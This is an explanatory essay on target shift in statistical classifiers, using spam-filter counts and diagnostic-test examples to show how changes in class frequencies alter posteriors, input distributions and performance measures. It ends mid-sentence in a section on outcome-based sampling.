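# Target shift (prior probability shift): what it holds fixed, and why the input distribution and the posterior change

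## Two ways to split a joint distribution, and the part that target shift holds fixed

Target shift is a change in the population to which a statistical classifier is applied, in which some classes become more common and others rarer, but the members of each class look the same as before. For example, more patients have pneumonia in January than in August, but the chest X-ray of a pneumonia patient looks much the same in both months. Target shift is also called prior probability shift and label shift, which Tasche (2026) treats as synonyms in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*.

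Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give figures for the pneumonia case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A team trains a classifier in August on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% have pneumonia. In January the same classifier flags 5% of patients. The classifier has not changed, so the mix of incoming X-rays must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because the classifier's probabilities still reflect the low August rate and will be too low in doubtful cases.

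So a change in class frequencies alone can make a classifier's probabilities wrong, even though the disease and its appearance are the same. Explaining this takes a little probability, which we can introduce with a table of emails.

### One word in 4,601 emails

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard Labs collected 4,601 emails, some of them spam. *Tutorial 3*, an online statistics exercise that uses this collection, records which of 48 words each message contains. The counts for the word "free" are as follows.

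| | Spam | Not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" present | 989 | 252 | 1,241 |
| "free" absent | 824 | 2,536 | 3,360 |
| Total | 1,813 | 2,788 | 4,601 |

The classifier is given the input, x, and has to predict the label, y. Here, x is whether the word is present, and y is whether the message is spam. In a real system, x would be the whole message, or an image with millions of pixels, but the definitions are the same.

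Dividing the four inner cells by 4,601 gives the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of input and label. About 21.5% of the emails are spam and contain "free". The totals in the margins give the two marginal distributions. The bottom row gives the class prior p(y), where 39.4% of emails are spam, and the right-hand column gives the input marginal p(x), where 27.0% of emails contain "free".

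Dividing each cell by its column or row total gives a conditional distribution. Dividing by the column total gives the class-conditional distribution p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within one class. For example, "free" occurs in 54.6% of spam and 9.0% of other mail. Dividing by the row total gives the posterior p(y|x), the probability of a class given the input. A message with "free" is spam 79.7% of the time, and a message without it is spam 24.5% of the time. The 54.6% and the 79.7% have the same numerator, the 989 spam messages containing "free", but different denominators: 1,813 spam messages for the first and 1,241 messages containing the word for the second.

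Multiplying a conditional by the matching marginal restores the cell, and one can do this along the columns or along the rows:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

For spam containing "free", 0.394 × 0.546 and 0.270 × 0.797 both come to 0.215. Setting the two products equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(y) p(x|y) over all classes

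Classroom problems about spam tend to give the class prior and the class-conditional probabilities and ask for the posterior. Lee, in *Notes on Naive Bayes Classifiers for Spam Filtering*, supposes that 40% of email is spam and that a certain drug name occurs in 10% of spam and 0.5% of other mail. By Bayes' rule, a message with that name is then 93% likely to be spam. Piech (2017), in *Conditional Probability and Bayes Theorem*, sets a similar problem with forged headers and takes the spam share to be 60%. Either prior could be right for some mailbox in some year. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025, and Bisson (2018) reported the company's figure for 2017 as 56%.

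### What a generative and a discriminative model learn

The two products are equal, but they suggest different accounts of how the data are generated. In the generative view, p(y)p(x|y), we draw a class and then an input from that class. In the discriminative view, p(x)p(y|x), we draw an input and then a class for it.

Classifiers can be divided in the same way. Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* defines generative classifiers as those that model the joint distribution and get the posterior from it by Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes is the standard example. To build the filter that Lee describes, one calculates the share of training messages that are spam and, for each word, the share of spam and the share of other mail containing it. The filter multiplies these word rates together as if words occurred independently within a class. Lee admits that they do not, but without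 some such simplification there are too many word combinations to count. MIT's course notes, *Discriminative vs Generative Classification*, say that a full table needs about 2^d parameters per class for d yes-or-no features, which is roughly 281 trillion for the 48 words in the Hewlett-Packard data.

A discriminative classifier models the posterior directly, without modelling p(x|y) or p(x). Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes, adds up a weight for each word present and converts the sum into a probability of spam. A neural network trained on labelled examples to output class probabilities is also discriminative. Ng and Jordan cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly rather than first solve the harder problem of modelling p(x|y). They show that logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes with unlimited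 data, but that naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error limit with far fewer examples. Under their conditions, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for naive Bayes, and in proportion to the number of features for logistic regression.

Under target shift, it matters how each model represents the class prior. Naive Bayes stores the spam share as a separate number, so an operator who learns that it has changed can overwrite it. A discriminative model has only the posterior, which combines the spam share of the training data with the evidence from the words.

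### Dataset shift and its special cases

Let p now be the training distribution, which produced the labelled examples, and q the deployment distribution, which produces the cases the classifier is used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the two joint distributions, that is, q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y).

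That definition is too broad to support any method of correction. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which everyone starts calling cats dogs and dogs cats. The photographs stay the same, but every label is now wrong. Nobody could distinguish this from no change at all using only unlabelled photographs. Any workable method therefore has to assume that some part of the joint distribution stays the same, and the factors in the two factorisations are natural candidates. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) obtains the familiar types of shift by holding one factor fixed and letting the other in the same factorisation change. Adding conditional shift, a name from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), completes the four possible cases.

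| Factorisation | Stays fixed | Changes | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Inputs within each class | Class prior | Target shift |
| Generative | Class prior | Inputs within each class | Conditional shift |
| Discriminative | Posterior | Input marginal | Covariate shift |
| Discriminative | Input marginal | Posterior | Concept shift |

Target shift means that q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every class y, while q(y) ≠ p(y) for at least one class, so the deployment distribution is q(y)p(x|y). Covariate shift means that q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every input x, while q(x) ≠ p(x), so the deployment distribution is q(x)p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues also attach a direction of causation to each definition, but the equations do not require one.

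Their example of target shift has a single numerical input. The inputs form a bell curve centred at −2 for one class and at 2 for the other. The classes are equally common in training but split 30% to 70% in deployment. Both curves keep their position and width, and only their proportions in the mixture change.

The Hewlett-Packard emails show how strong it is to assume that the class-conditional distribution stays fixed. The word "george" occurs in 772 of the 2,788 legitimate messages and in only 8 of the spam messages, which makes sense for mail collected at one company but little sense elsewhere. If Hewlett-Packard began to receive more spam of the same kind, that would be target shift. If another company installed the filter, "george" would presumably be much rarer in its legitimate mail. The class-conditional distribution would then be different, so the assumption would be false whatever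 the share of spam.

A paper's terminology is also not a reliable guide to which assumption it makes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines "label shift" as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) held fixed. But the frequency of a class is its posterior averaged over the inputs, so if the posterior stays fixed, p(y) can change only when p(x) does. The definition therefore describes cases of covariate shift. In the email table, raising the spam share to 56% while keeping the posteriors at 79.7% and 24.5% would require "free" to appear in 57% of all messages, up from 27%. Target shift instead holds fixed the rates at which "free" appears in spam (54.6%) and in non-spam (9.0%).

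All of this also applies when the label is a number, as in a regression that predicts blood pressure. Tasche's definitions cover numerical labels, and *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses "prior probability shift" as the general term and "label shift" for categorical outcomes. The sums are easier to follow with classes, though.

### The word "target", and the class weights

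"Target" has two meanings in this literature. In "target shift" it is the variable to be predicted; the abstract of *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* opens with "Let X denote the feature and Y the target". Researchers who adapt models to new settings also call the training distribution the "source" distribution and the deployment distribution the "target" distribution. Lipton and colleagues use the word both ways on a single page. Covariate shift also changes the "target distribution" in the second sense, but it is not target shift. The terms "training distribution" and "deployment distribution" avoid this ambiguity.

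The letters vary as well. Lipton and colleagues write p for training and q for deployment, and their convention applies throughout here. Dive into Deep Learning has them the other way round in its correction formulas, so anyone copying a ratio from one text into the other will turn it upside down. The ratio in question is the class weight:

w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

The weight w(y) measures how much more or less common a class has become. If the email table is the training data and spam makes up 56% of mail in deployment, Kaspersky's figure for 2017, then w(spam) is 0.56/0.394, or 1.42, and w(not spam) is 0.44/0.606, or 0.73. The average of the weights, weighted by the training class proportions, is always 1, so with two classes, one weight and the training prior determine the other weight.

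Under target shift, the ratios w(y) = q(y)/p(y), one for each label, describe the whole change. Dividing q(y)p(x|y) by p(y)p(x|y) leaves w(y), so every combination of input and label becomes more or less common by a factor that depends only on the label, however complicated the inputs are.

The division fails if p(y) is zero, so we also assume the support condition, which requires every class with q(y) > 0 to have p(y) > 0. This means every class that occurs in deployment must have occurred in training. A classifier trained on chest X-rays from 2018, for example, had no COVID-19 patients from which to learn p(x|y) for that class, and no weight could make up for their absence. A class that disappears in deployment causes no problem because its weight is zero.

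Tasche requires of the joint distribution that any event with probability zero in training also have probability zero in deployment, which he calls "a rather strong assumption". Target shift makes this easier to satisfy because the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, so it is enough to check that every class in deployment also occurred in training. Under covariate shift, one has to check the inputs themselves, and with photographs or free text it is much harder to be confident that training covered everything that will appear in deployment.

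### Which factors move

Target shift replaces p(y) with q(y) in the generative factorisation p(y)p(x|y) and leaves p(x|y) unchanged. Both factors of the discriminative factorisation p(x)p(y|x) generally change. The input marginal p(x) changes because it averages p(x|y) over the classes, whose proportions have changed. The posterior p(y|x) changes because it depends on the class prior through Bayes' rule. For example, suppose spam becomes more common but word frequencies within spam and within legitimate mail stay the same. If "free" is more common in spam, more messages will contain it, and a message that contains it will be more likely to be spam.

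Target shift can leave the posterior unchanged. If each input can belong to only one class, as with clear photographs of cats and dogs, every posterior is 0 or 1, and making dogs more common does not alter it. Dive into Deep Learning points out that target shift and covariate shift can then both hold. It says methods based on target shift are often preferable in such cases, because a short list of class frequencies is easier to handle than a distribution over images.

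A classifier's measured performance can change even if it makes the same decision for every input. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy depends on the class prior, so an automatic monitor may raise an alarm over a change in class balance alone. For example, a crude filter that flags every message containing "free" correctly classifies 54.6% of spam and 91.0% of other mail in the Hewlett-Packard collection, for an overall accuracy of 76.6%. If spam made up 56% of the mail and both class-conditionals stayed the same, its accuracy would drop to 70.6%.

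A change in the class prior can move the best decision boundary, the line between inputs assigned to different classes, although the same paper counts such a change as "virtual drift", in which the boundary stays valid. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two classes follow overlapping bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, and their shares change from equal to 20% and 80%. The best boundary moves towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps the old one makes more errors than necessary.

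## 1950s to 1970s: diagnostic tests, base rates and what Bayes' rule forces to change

In the middle of the twentieth century, doctors and clinical psychologists worked out how class frequencies affect a classifier by studying diagnostic tests. A diagnostic test is about the simplest kind of classifier. The label y is whether a person has the disease, the input x is the test result, positive or negative, and the class prior is the prevalence of the disease, which psychologists also call its base rate.

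The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Each describes a single class, so both are determined by p(x|y). A doctor who has a test result needs p(y|x). The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that come from ill people, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that come from healthy people. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, point out that the purpose of a test is to make a diagnosis, and that sensitivity and specificity do not give the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

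### Base rates in the clinic

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied this to psychological tests. They had noticed that colleagues tended to treat sensitivity and predictive value as the same number, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same mistake. If 90% of depressed patients show some sign, the percentage of patients with the sign who are depressed may not be 90%, because it also depends on how many patients are not depressed and how many of those show the sign.

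Meehl and Rosen proposed that a useful test should lead to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 84% of patients do not have a disorder, a psychologist can be right 84% of the time by never diagnosing it. Meehl and Rosen complained that most published tests were difficult or impossible to judge by this standard, partly because their authors almost never reported base rates.

Vrieze's (2016) lecture slides, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, give a real example from one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. A cutting score of 90 identifies every true case and correctly clears 68% of the other patients. Where 45% of patients are cases, the scale classifies about 82% of patients correctly, compared with about 55% if no one were ever diagnosed. Where 16% are cases, the scale classifies about 74% correctly, compared with about 84% if no one were diagnosed. The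 same scale with the same cutting score is therefore more accurate than never diagnosing anyone in the first population, but less accurate in the second.

Rosen had already argued in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) that the limits on predicting suicide apply to any infrequent event. Vrieze quotes a base rate of about 1% for patients who have a plan for suicide but deny that they intend to carry it out. Suppose a test for this had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag 9 of the 10 true cases and 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of the flagged patients would be true cases. The test would classify 90% of the patients correctly, fewer than the 99% classified correctly by predicting no suicides at all.

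However, Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every error equally, which is hard to defend here. If missing a suicide is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, then by Vrieze's arithmetic it is better to admit all of these patients than none. A doctor needs the posterior for that calculation because it determines how much weight each kind of error should get.

### One test at two prevalences

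Suppose we give a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 to 1,000 people from a population where half are ill and to 1,000 from a population where 10% are ill. We assume that ill people respond to the test the same way in both populations, and that healthy people do too. This is target shift, with the first population as the training distribution p and the second as the deployment distribution q.

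| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 90 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 10 |
| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 90 |
| Healthy, negative result | 450 | 810 |
| Share of results that are positive | 50% | 18% |
| Share of positives who are ill | 90% | 50% |
| Share of negatives who are healthy | 90% | 98.8% |

Positive results fall from 50% to 18% of all results, and the chance that someone with a positive result is ill falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The second population has nine healthy people for every ill one, and a healthy person is one-ninth as likely as an ill person to test positive, so the two groups produce the same number of positive results. Someone with a negative result is more likely to be healthy than in the first population.

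At 50% prevalence, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value are both 0.9, which may be one reason people confuse them. They have the same numerator, so they are equal only when as many people test positive as are ill (here, 500 of each).

The predictive value moves further at more extreme prevalences. Unbound Medicine's *Use of Tests in Diagnosis and Management* reports that a positive result from a test with these same two rates means a 0.08 chance of disease at 1% prevalence and a 0.999 chance at 99%. NPS's *The sensitivity and specificity of tests* gives a clinical example, the exercise ECG, with angiography used to establish who had heart disease. The ECG has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 in two groups. Its positive predictive value is 0.86 in the first group, which implies that about half of that group were ill. In the second, a community sample of 1,000 people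 with 100 ill, it is 0.38.

By the late 1970s this was a practical concern for family doctors, who see a much lower prevalence of serious disease than hospital specialists do. Wiegert and Wiegert (1979), in *The Impact of Disease Prevalence on the Predictive Value of Laboratory Tests*, called prevalence the most important but least understood factor in the usefulness of a test result, and added that a test that does not help with diagnosis still costs money.

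### Deriving the new input marginal and posterior

The same reasoning works for any number of classes and any kind of input. In any population, the frequency of an input is the average of its frequencies within the classes, weighted by how common each class is. For the deployment distribution, with Σ standing for a sum over all classes y, this gives

q(x) = Σ q(y) q(x|y)

Under target shift, q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so we can substitute it:

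q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y)

For a positive result in the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, as in the table.

A discriminative model has no estimate of p(x|y), so it is useful to have a version that uses the posterior instead. Bayes' rule in the training distribution gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). When we substitute this into the sum, q(y) over p(y) becomes the class weight w(y), and p(x) comes outside because it is the same for every class. Dividing both sides by p(x) then gives

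q(x) / p(x) = Σ w(y) p(y|x)

The right-hand side, r(x), is the average weight of the classes that x might belong to. In the example, w(ill) is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and w(healthy) is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For a positive result, r(x) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.36, so positive results fall from 50% to 18%. For a negative result, it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.64, so negative results rise from 50% to 82%. Since r(x) is an average of the class weights, it lies between the smallest and the largest, so no input can become more common by a larger factor than the class that grew the most.

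For the posterior, apply Bayes' rule in the deployment distribution, again with p(x|y) in place of q(x|y):

q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x)

Substituting for p(x|y) and q(x) as before, p(x) cancels, and what remains is

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / r(x)

Each class's new posterior probability is its old one times the class's weight, divided by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of illness is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.36 = 0.5 after a positive result. After a negative result it is 0.2 × 0.1 / 1.64 = 0.012, which matches the 10 ill people among 820 negatives.

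Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derives a version of this formula for any dataset shift that meets the support condition. It includes an extra factor for each class, which measures how much more or less common the input x has become within that class. Under target shift, these factors all equal 1. The target shift version is popular because the factors are generally unknown, which makes the general formula hard to use.

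The formula also shows that the probability of a class rises at x if its weight is above the average r(x), and falls if it is below. With two classes, the class that has become more common gains probability at every input where there is any doubt, but with three or more it may not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) illustrates target shift with several diseases that share symptoms, each producing them at a fixed rate. Suppose colds fall from 60% to 36% of a clinic's patients, pneumonia rises from 20% to 24%, and flu rises from 20% to 40%. The weights are 0.6, 1.2 and 2. If a patient's symptoms rule out a cold and used to make pneumonia and flu equally likely, the probability of pneumonia falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though pneumonia has become more common, because flu has grown by a larger factor.

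Using old posteriors in a new population can also give a badly wrong estimate of prevalence. A clinic that still took 0.9 and 0.1 as the chances of illness after a positive and a negative result would see 18% of its patients test positive. It would then calculate that 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1, or 24.4%, of its patients were ill, when the true figure is 10%. For this reason, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, say that a classifier's probabilities need recalibrating before anyone averages them to estimate prevalence. This problem has had a large literature of its own since 2002.

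The 24.4% would have been correct under covariate shift, which holds the posteriors fixed. The unlabelled test results don't indicate which calculation to use. Tasche (2023) makes the general point in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that, without labels from deployment, one cannot distinguish target shift from covariate shift from the data alone. The choice has to be based on knowledge of how the population changed.

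### The same constant at every input

The change in the posterior looks more regular when we write it in odds. The odds of class a against class b are the probability of a divided by the probability of b. In that ratio r(x) cancels, leaving

q(a|x) / q(b|x) = [w(a) / w(b)] × p(a|x) / p(b|x)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds in deployment = log-odds in training + log [w(a) / w(b)]

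The added term depends on the two classes and is the same for every x. In the example it is log(0.2/1.8), or about −2.2 using natural logarithms, so adding it divides the odds by 9. The odds of illness fall from 9:1 to 1:1 after a positive result, and from 1:9 to 1:81 after a negative one.

Clinicians know this in odds form, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, p(x|ill) / p(x|healthy). The likelihood ratio depends only on the class-conditional distributions, so target shift changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio. Vrieze works through a test with a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.9 at two clinics, one with a prevalence of 25% and the other with 1%, and then adds a second test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95. The second test is independent of the first among ill people and among healthy people, so their likelihood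 ratios of 8.75 and 14 multiply. Vrieze combines the two tests only for the first clinic, but the same calculation works for the second.

| Evidence | Odds at 25% prevalence | Probability | Odds at 1% prevalence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.333 | 25% | 0.0101 | 1% |
| First test positive | 2.92 | 74% | 0.0884 | 8% |
| Both tests positive | 40.8 | 98% | 1.24 | 55% |

In every row, the odds at the second clinic are 1/33 of the odds at the first. The probabilities fall by 24, 66 and 43 percentage points, with no obvious pattern. The factor of 33 would stay the same if the clinics added more tests or replaced them with a million-pixel X-ray.

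This makes a model of the posterior fairly easy to correct, at least if the new class frequencies are known. For two classes, the correction adds one number to the log odds. In a logistic regression, that number goes into the intercept, as researchers who sampled by outcome later showed. One can also keep the model unchanged and move the decision threshold. In the 0.9/0.9 example, if the model was fitted at 50% prevalence, illness is the more likely diagnosis at 10% prevalence only when the model's posterior is above 0.9.

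However, the formula assumes that the original posterior was right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident, so their estimates may need calibrating first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that any remaining error stays the same size in log-odds, because the correction adds the same constant to the true and estimated values, but the error in probability can grow or shrink. Suppose a model gives 0.95 where the true posterior is 0.90. Dividing both odds by 9 changes these to 0.68 and 0.50, so the error grows from 5 points to 18. If the model gives 0.60 where the true posterior is 0.50, the same correction changes these to 0.14 and 0.10, so the error shrinks from 10 points to about 4.

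### When the posterior does not change

At an input x that still occurs in deployment, the posterior stays the same exactly when all the classes possible at x, meaning those with p(y|x) > 0, have the same weight w(y). The new posterior is the old one times w(y)/r(x), so for a possible class it is unchanged only if w(y) = r(x). If this holds for every possible class, they all have the same weight. Conversely, if they all have the same weight, then r(x) equals that weight because it is their average, and the posterior doesn't change.

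With two classes, the weights cannot be equal after a shift. Their average over the training proportions is 1, so equal weights would both be 1, and the class frequencies would not have changed. The posterior therefore changes at every input that could belong to either class. It stays the same everywhere only if the classes are perfectly separable.

In that case target shift and covariate shift both hold, as with clear photographs of cats and dogs. González and colleagues give an example with a single numerical input, where one class is uniformly distributed between a and b, the other between c and d, and b is less than c. They separate the two kinds of shift by also requiring the class-conditional distributions to change under covariate shift. The usual definition doesn't require this, so under it a shift can be both kinds at once.

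Their example of handwritten digits shows how the condition works with more classes. A classifier trains on the digits 0 to 9 and then has to read binary numbers, which contain only 0s and 1s. If the digits in each setting are equally common, 0 and 1 have a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of zero. Clearly written digits keep the same posterior, and so does a smudge that could only be a 0 or a 1, since both have the same weight. But a smudge that was equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 is now certainly a 1, so González and colleagues are wrong to say that the posterior stays the same in this example.

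With more than two classes, the posteriors can therefore stay the same even if some classes overlap. Consider a classifier that identifies cat and dog breeds from photographs that may leave doubt about the breed but never about the species. If dogs become more common and every breed keeps its share within its species, all dog breeds have one weight and all cat breeds have another. Every posterior then stays the same, including the uncertain ones. Real changes in class frequencies are unlikely to be this tidy, so in practice some posteriors nearly always change when classes overlap.

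### When the input marginal does not change

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* treats a change in the overall distribution of inputs as a consequence of the change in class frequencies. That is usually right, and with two classes there is a short proof. Subtracting p(x) from q(x) gives

q(x) − p(x) = Σ [q(y) − p(y)] p(x|y)

The marginal stays the same if the sum over classes of each prior's change times its class-conditional distribution is zero for every x. With two classes, one class gains exactly the share that the other loses, so the sum is that share times the difference between the two class-conditional distributions. When the priors change, this is zero everywhere only if those distributions are identical. But then the input would carry no information about the class and, as González and colleagues say, a classifier would have nothing to learn.

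With three classes, this argument fails. The sum can be zero whenever the class-conditional distributions are linearly dependent, which means that some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, cancels out at every x. Suppose that classes A and B are different from each other and that the inputs of class C are an equal mixture of the two:

p(x|C) = ½ p(x|A) + ½ p(x|B)

If C gains 40 percentage points and A and B lose 20 each, the new members of C have the same distribution of inputs as the members that A and B lost. For example, suppose a test is positive for 90% of A, 10% of B and therefore 50% of C.

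| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of A, B and C | 40%, 40%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| Share of results that are positive | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of A after a positive result | 72% | 36% |
| Chance of B after a positive result | 8% | 4% |
| Chance of C after a positive result | 20% | 60% |

A laboratory that recorded only test results would see no change, even though the most likely diagnosis after a positive result has changed from A to C. Testing more patients would not reveal the change, because the two populations produce the same results at the same rates. This is a serious obstacle to estimating class frequencies from unlabelled inputs.

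For a yes-or-no test with three classes, the obstacle is unavoidable. The rate of positive results fully describes each class-conditional distribution, and the middle of the three rates is always a mixture of the other two. Richer inputs leave more room for the distributions to be linearly independent. Exact dependence is probably rare with images or text, but a class whose distribution is close to a mixture of the others would be hard to distinguish from that mixture in any sample of realistic size.

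Target shift always changes the input marginal, the posterior, or both. Their product is the joint distribution, which determines the class frequencies, so if neither changed, the class frequencies would stay the same. With two classes whose input distributions overlap but differ, both the marginal and the posterior change.

### Which performance measures carry over

A classifier computes its output from x alone. If the inputs within a class have the same distribution before and after a shift, so do the classifier's decisions or scores for that class. Any measure computed within one class, or that compares classes without using their frequencies, therefore stays the same. Measures that pool the classes generally change, as the figures for the 0.9/0.9 test show.

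| Measure | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 9 | 9 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Illness rate where the stated probability is 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |

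Sensitivity and specificity are each a frequency within one true class, and the likelihood ratios are computed from them alone. With more than two classes, the entries of the confusion matrix are also within-class frequencies, as long as each is a share of its true class. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally considered stable for a given test, while predictive values vary with prevalence. Target shift guarantees that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but for real tests this has to be checked against data, and researchers have been finding exceptions since 1978.

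The ROC curve applies to tests that give a score. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible cutoff. Each point stays the same when only prevalence changes, so the curve does too. The area under it is the chance that a random ill person scores higher than a random healthy person, with ties counting as half, and it does not depend on prevalence.

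These measures assume that the cutoff stays the same. If someone corrects the posterior for the new prevalence but still diagnoses illness above 0.5, the same patients may get different diagnoses, and the sensitivity and specificity will change. With two classes, the correction adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, so it never changes the order in which the classifier ranks them. The ROC curve therefore stays the same, and the classifier moves to a different point on it.

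Precision, the usual name for positive predictive value in machine learning, depends on prevalence because its denominator includes false positives from the other class. It stays the same only in extreme cases, such as a test that never gives a false positive, which has a precision of 1 at any prevalence above zero. The F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, falls from 0.90 to 0.64 in the example.

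Calibration means that among all the cases to which a classifier gives a probability of, say, 0.9, 90% belong to the class. Suppose this is true in training for every score s, where s is the stated probability of illness. By the same derivation as before, with the score in place of x, the share of ill people among those with score s in deployment is

w(ill) s / [w(ill) s + w(healthy) (1 − s)]

This equals s only if s is 0 or 1, or if the two weights are equal. When the weights differ, a calibrated classifier therefore becomes miscalibrated at every score strictly between 0 and 1. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two samples that differ by target shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even a perfect model of the training posterior needs a correction before it is calibrated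 in deployment, so a loss of calibration does not necessarily indicate poor training. A classifier that was miscalibrated in training can also become calibrated if the shift happens to cancel its error.

Accuracy is less straightforward. It is the average of the rates at which the classifier correctly identifies each class, weighted by how common the classes are. For two classes, Vrieze writes it as prevalence times sensitivity plus the remaining share times specificity. If prevalence changes from p to q, accuracy therefore changes by

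(q − p) × (sensitivity − specificity)

This is zero if sensitivity and specificity are equal, so the 0.9/0.9 test keeps its accuracy of 0.9. With more than two classes, accuracy stays the same if the classifier identifies every class equally well or the gains and losses happen to cancel.

Most tests do not have equal sensitivity and specificity. *Overall Diagnostic Accuracy is dependent on the Prevalence* takes a test for coronary disease with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91%, and calculates an accuracy of 0.894 at a prevalence of 5%, 0.755 at 50% and 0.631 at 90%. Accuracy is highest where most people are healthy because the test is better at recognising healthy people. But calling everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time at 5% prevalence, and calling everyone ill would be right 90% of the time at 90% prevalence. Of the three cases, the test therefore meets Meehl and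 Rosen's standard only at 50%. The 0.9/0.9 test has the same weakness to a lesser degree. At 10% prevalence its accuracy of 0.9 is no better than calling everyone healthy, and at any lower prevalence it is worse.

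## 1970s to 2001: sampling by outcome and the effect on a model of the posterior

A hospital and a family practice naturally see different rates of disease, but researchers can also create such a difference by choosing how many members of each class to include in a study. Epidemiologists, economists and machine learning researchers have all done this, mostly because the class that interested them was rare.

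King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, use an example from political science with data on pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War. Of 303,814 observations, only 1,042 (0.34%) are pairs at war, and most of the others are pairs like Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have little to do with each other. Adding a new variable would mean looking it up for every observation. King and Zeng recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save about 99% of the costs that depend on the number of observations. They see little reason to collect more than two to five peaceful pairs per war, because each extra pair adds less information than the one before.

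Epidemiologists call a study that samples by outcome a case-control study. They recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), then compare their past exposures. Economists call this kind of sampling choice-based sampling. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, studied travel decisions, where it is cheaper to find bus passengers on a bus than by knocking on doors. They noted that students, workers and patients also cluster according to the choices they have made. In machine learning, the usual name is rebalancing, which can be done by undersampling (deleting examples of the common class) or oversampling (duplicating examples of the rare one).

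### Selecting on the label alone

In all these designs the sample is the training distribution p and the population is the deployment distribution q. Suppose that a case's chance of entering the sample depends on its label y but not on its input x. By Bayes' rule within class y,

p(x|y) = q(x|y) × P(sampled | x, y) / P(sampled | y)

The two sampling probabilities are equal by assumption, so p(x|y) = q(x|y).

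This is target shift, and the proof doesn't depend on the direction of causation between input and label. In a case-control study of smoking and lung cancer, the input (smoking) is a cause of the label (cancer). The smoking habits of the sampled cancer patients still match those of cancer patients in general, because the researcher picked them without regard to smoking.

But the assumption is easy to break by accident. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its cases from the liver cancer patients at a local hospital and its controls from the whole US population. The patients had to seek care, find the right specialist and have the right tests, but the controls did not, so the study selects on x as well as y, and differently for each class. One remedy is to take the controls from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy, although the results then apply only to people like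 them. Rebalancing has the same weakness. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that a non-random choice of examples to delete or duplicate can introduce bias if the choice is correlated with some property of the examples.

### Why only the intercept changes

Logistic regression models the log-odds as a straight line, α + βx, or a sum with one slope for each input if there are several. Suppose this is correct in the population, and that the researcher samples a share k(1) of the cases and k(0) of the controls. Sampling multiplies the odds of being a case by k(1)/k(0) at every x, so

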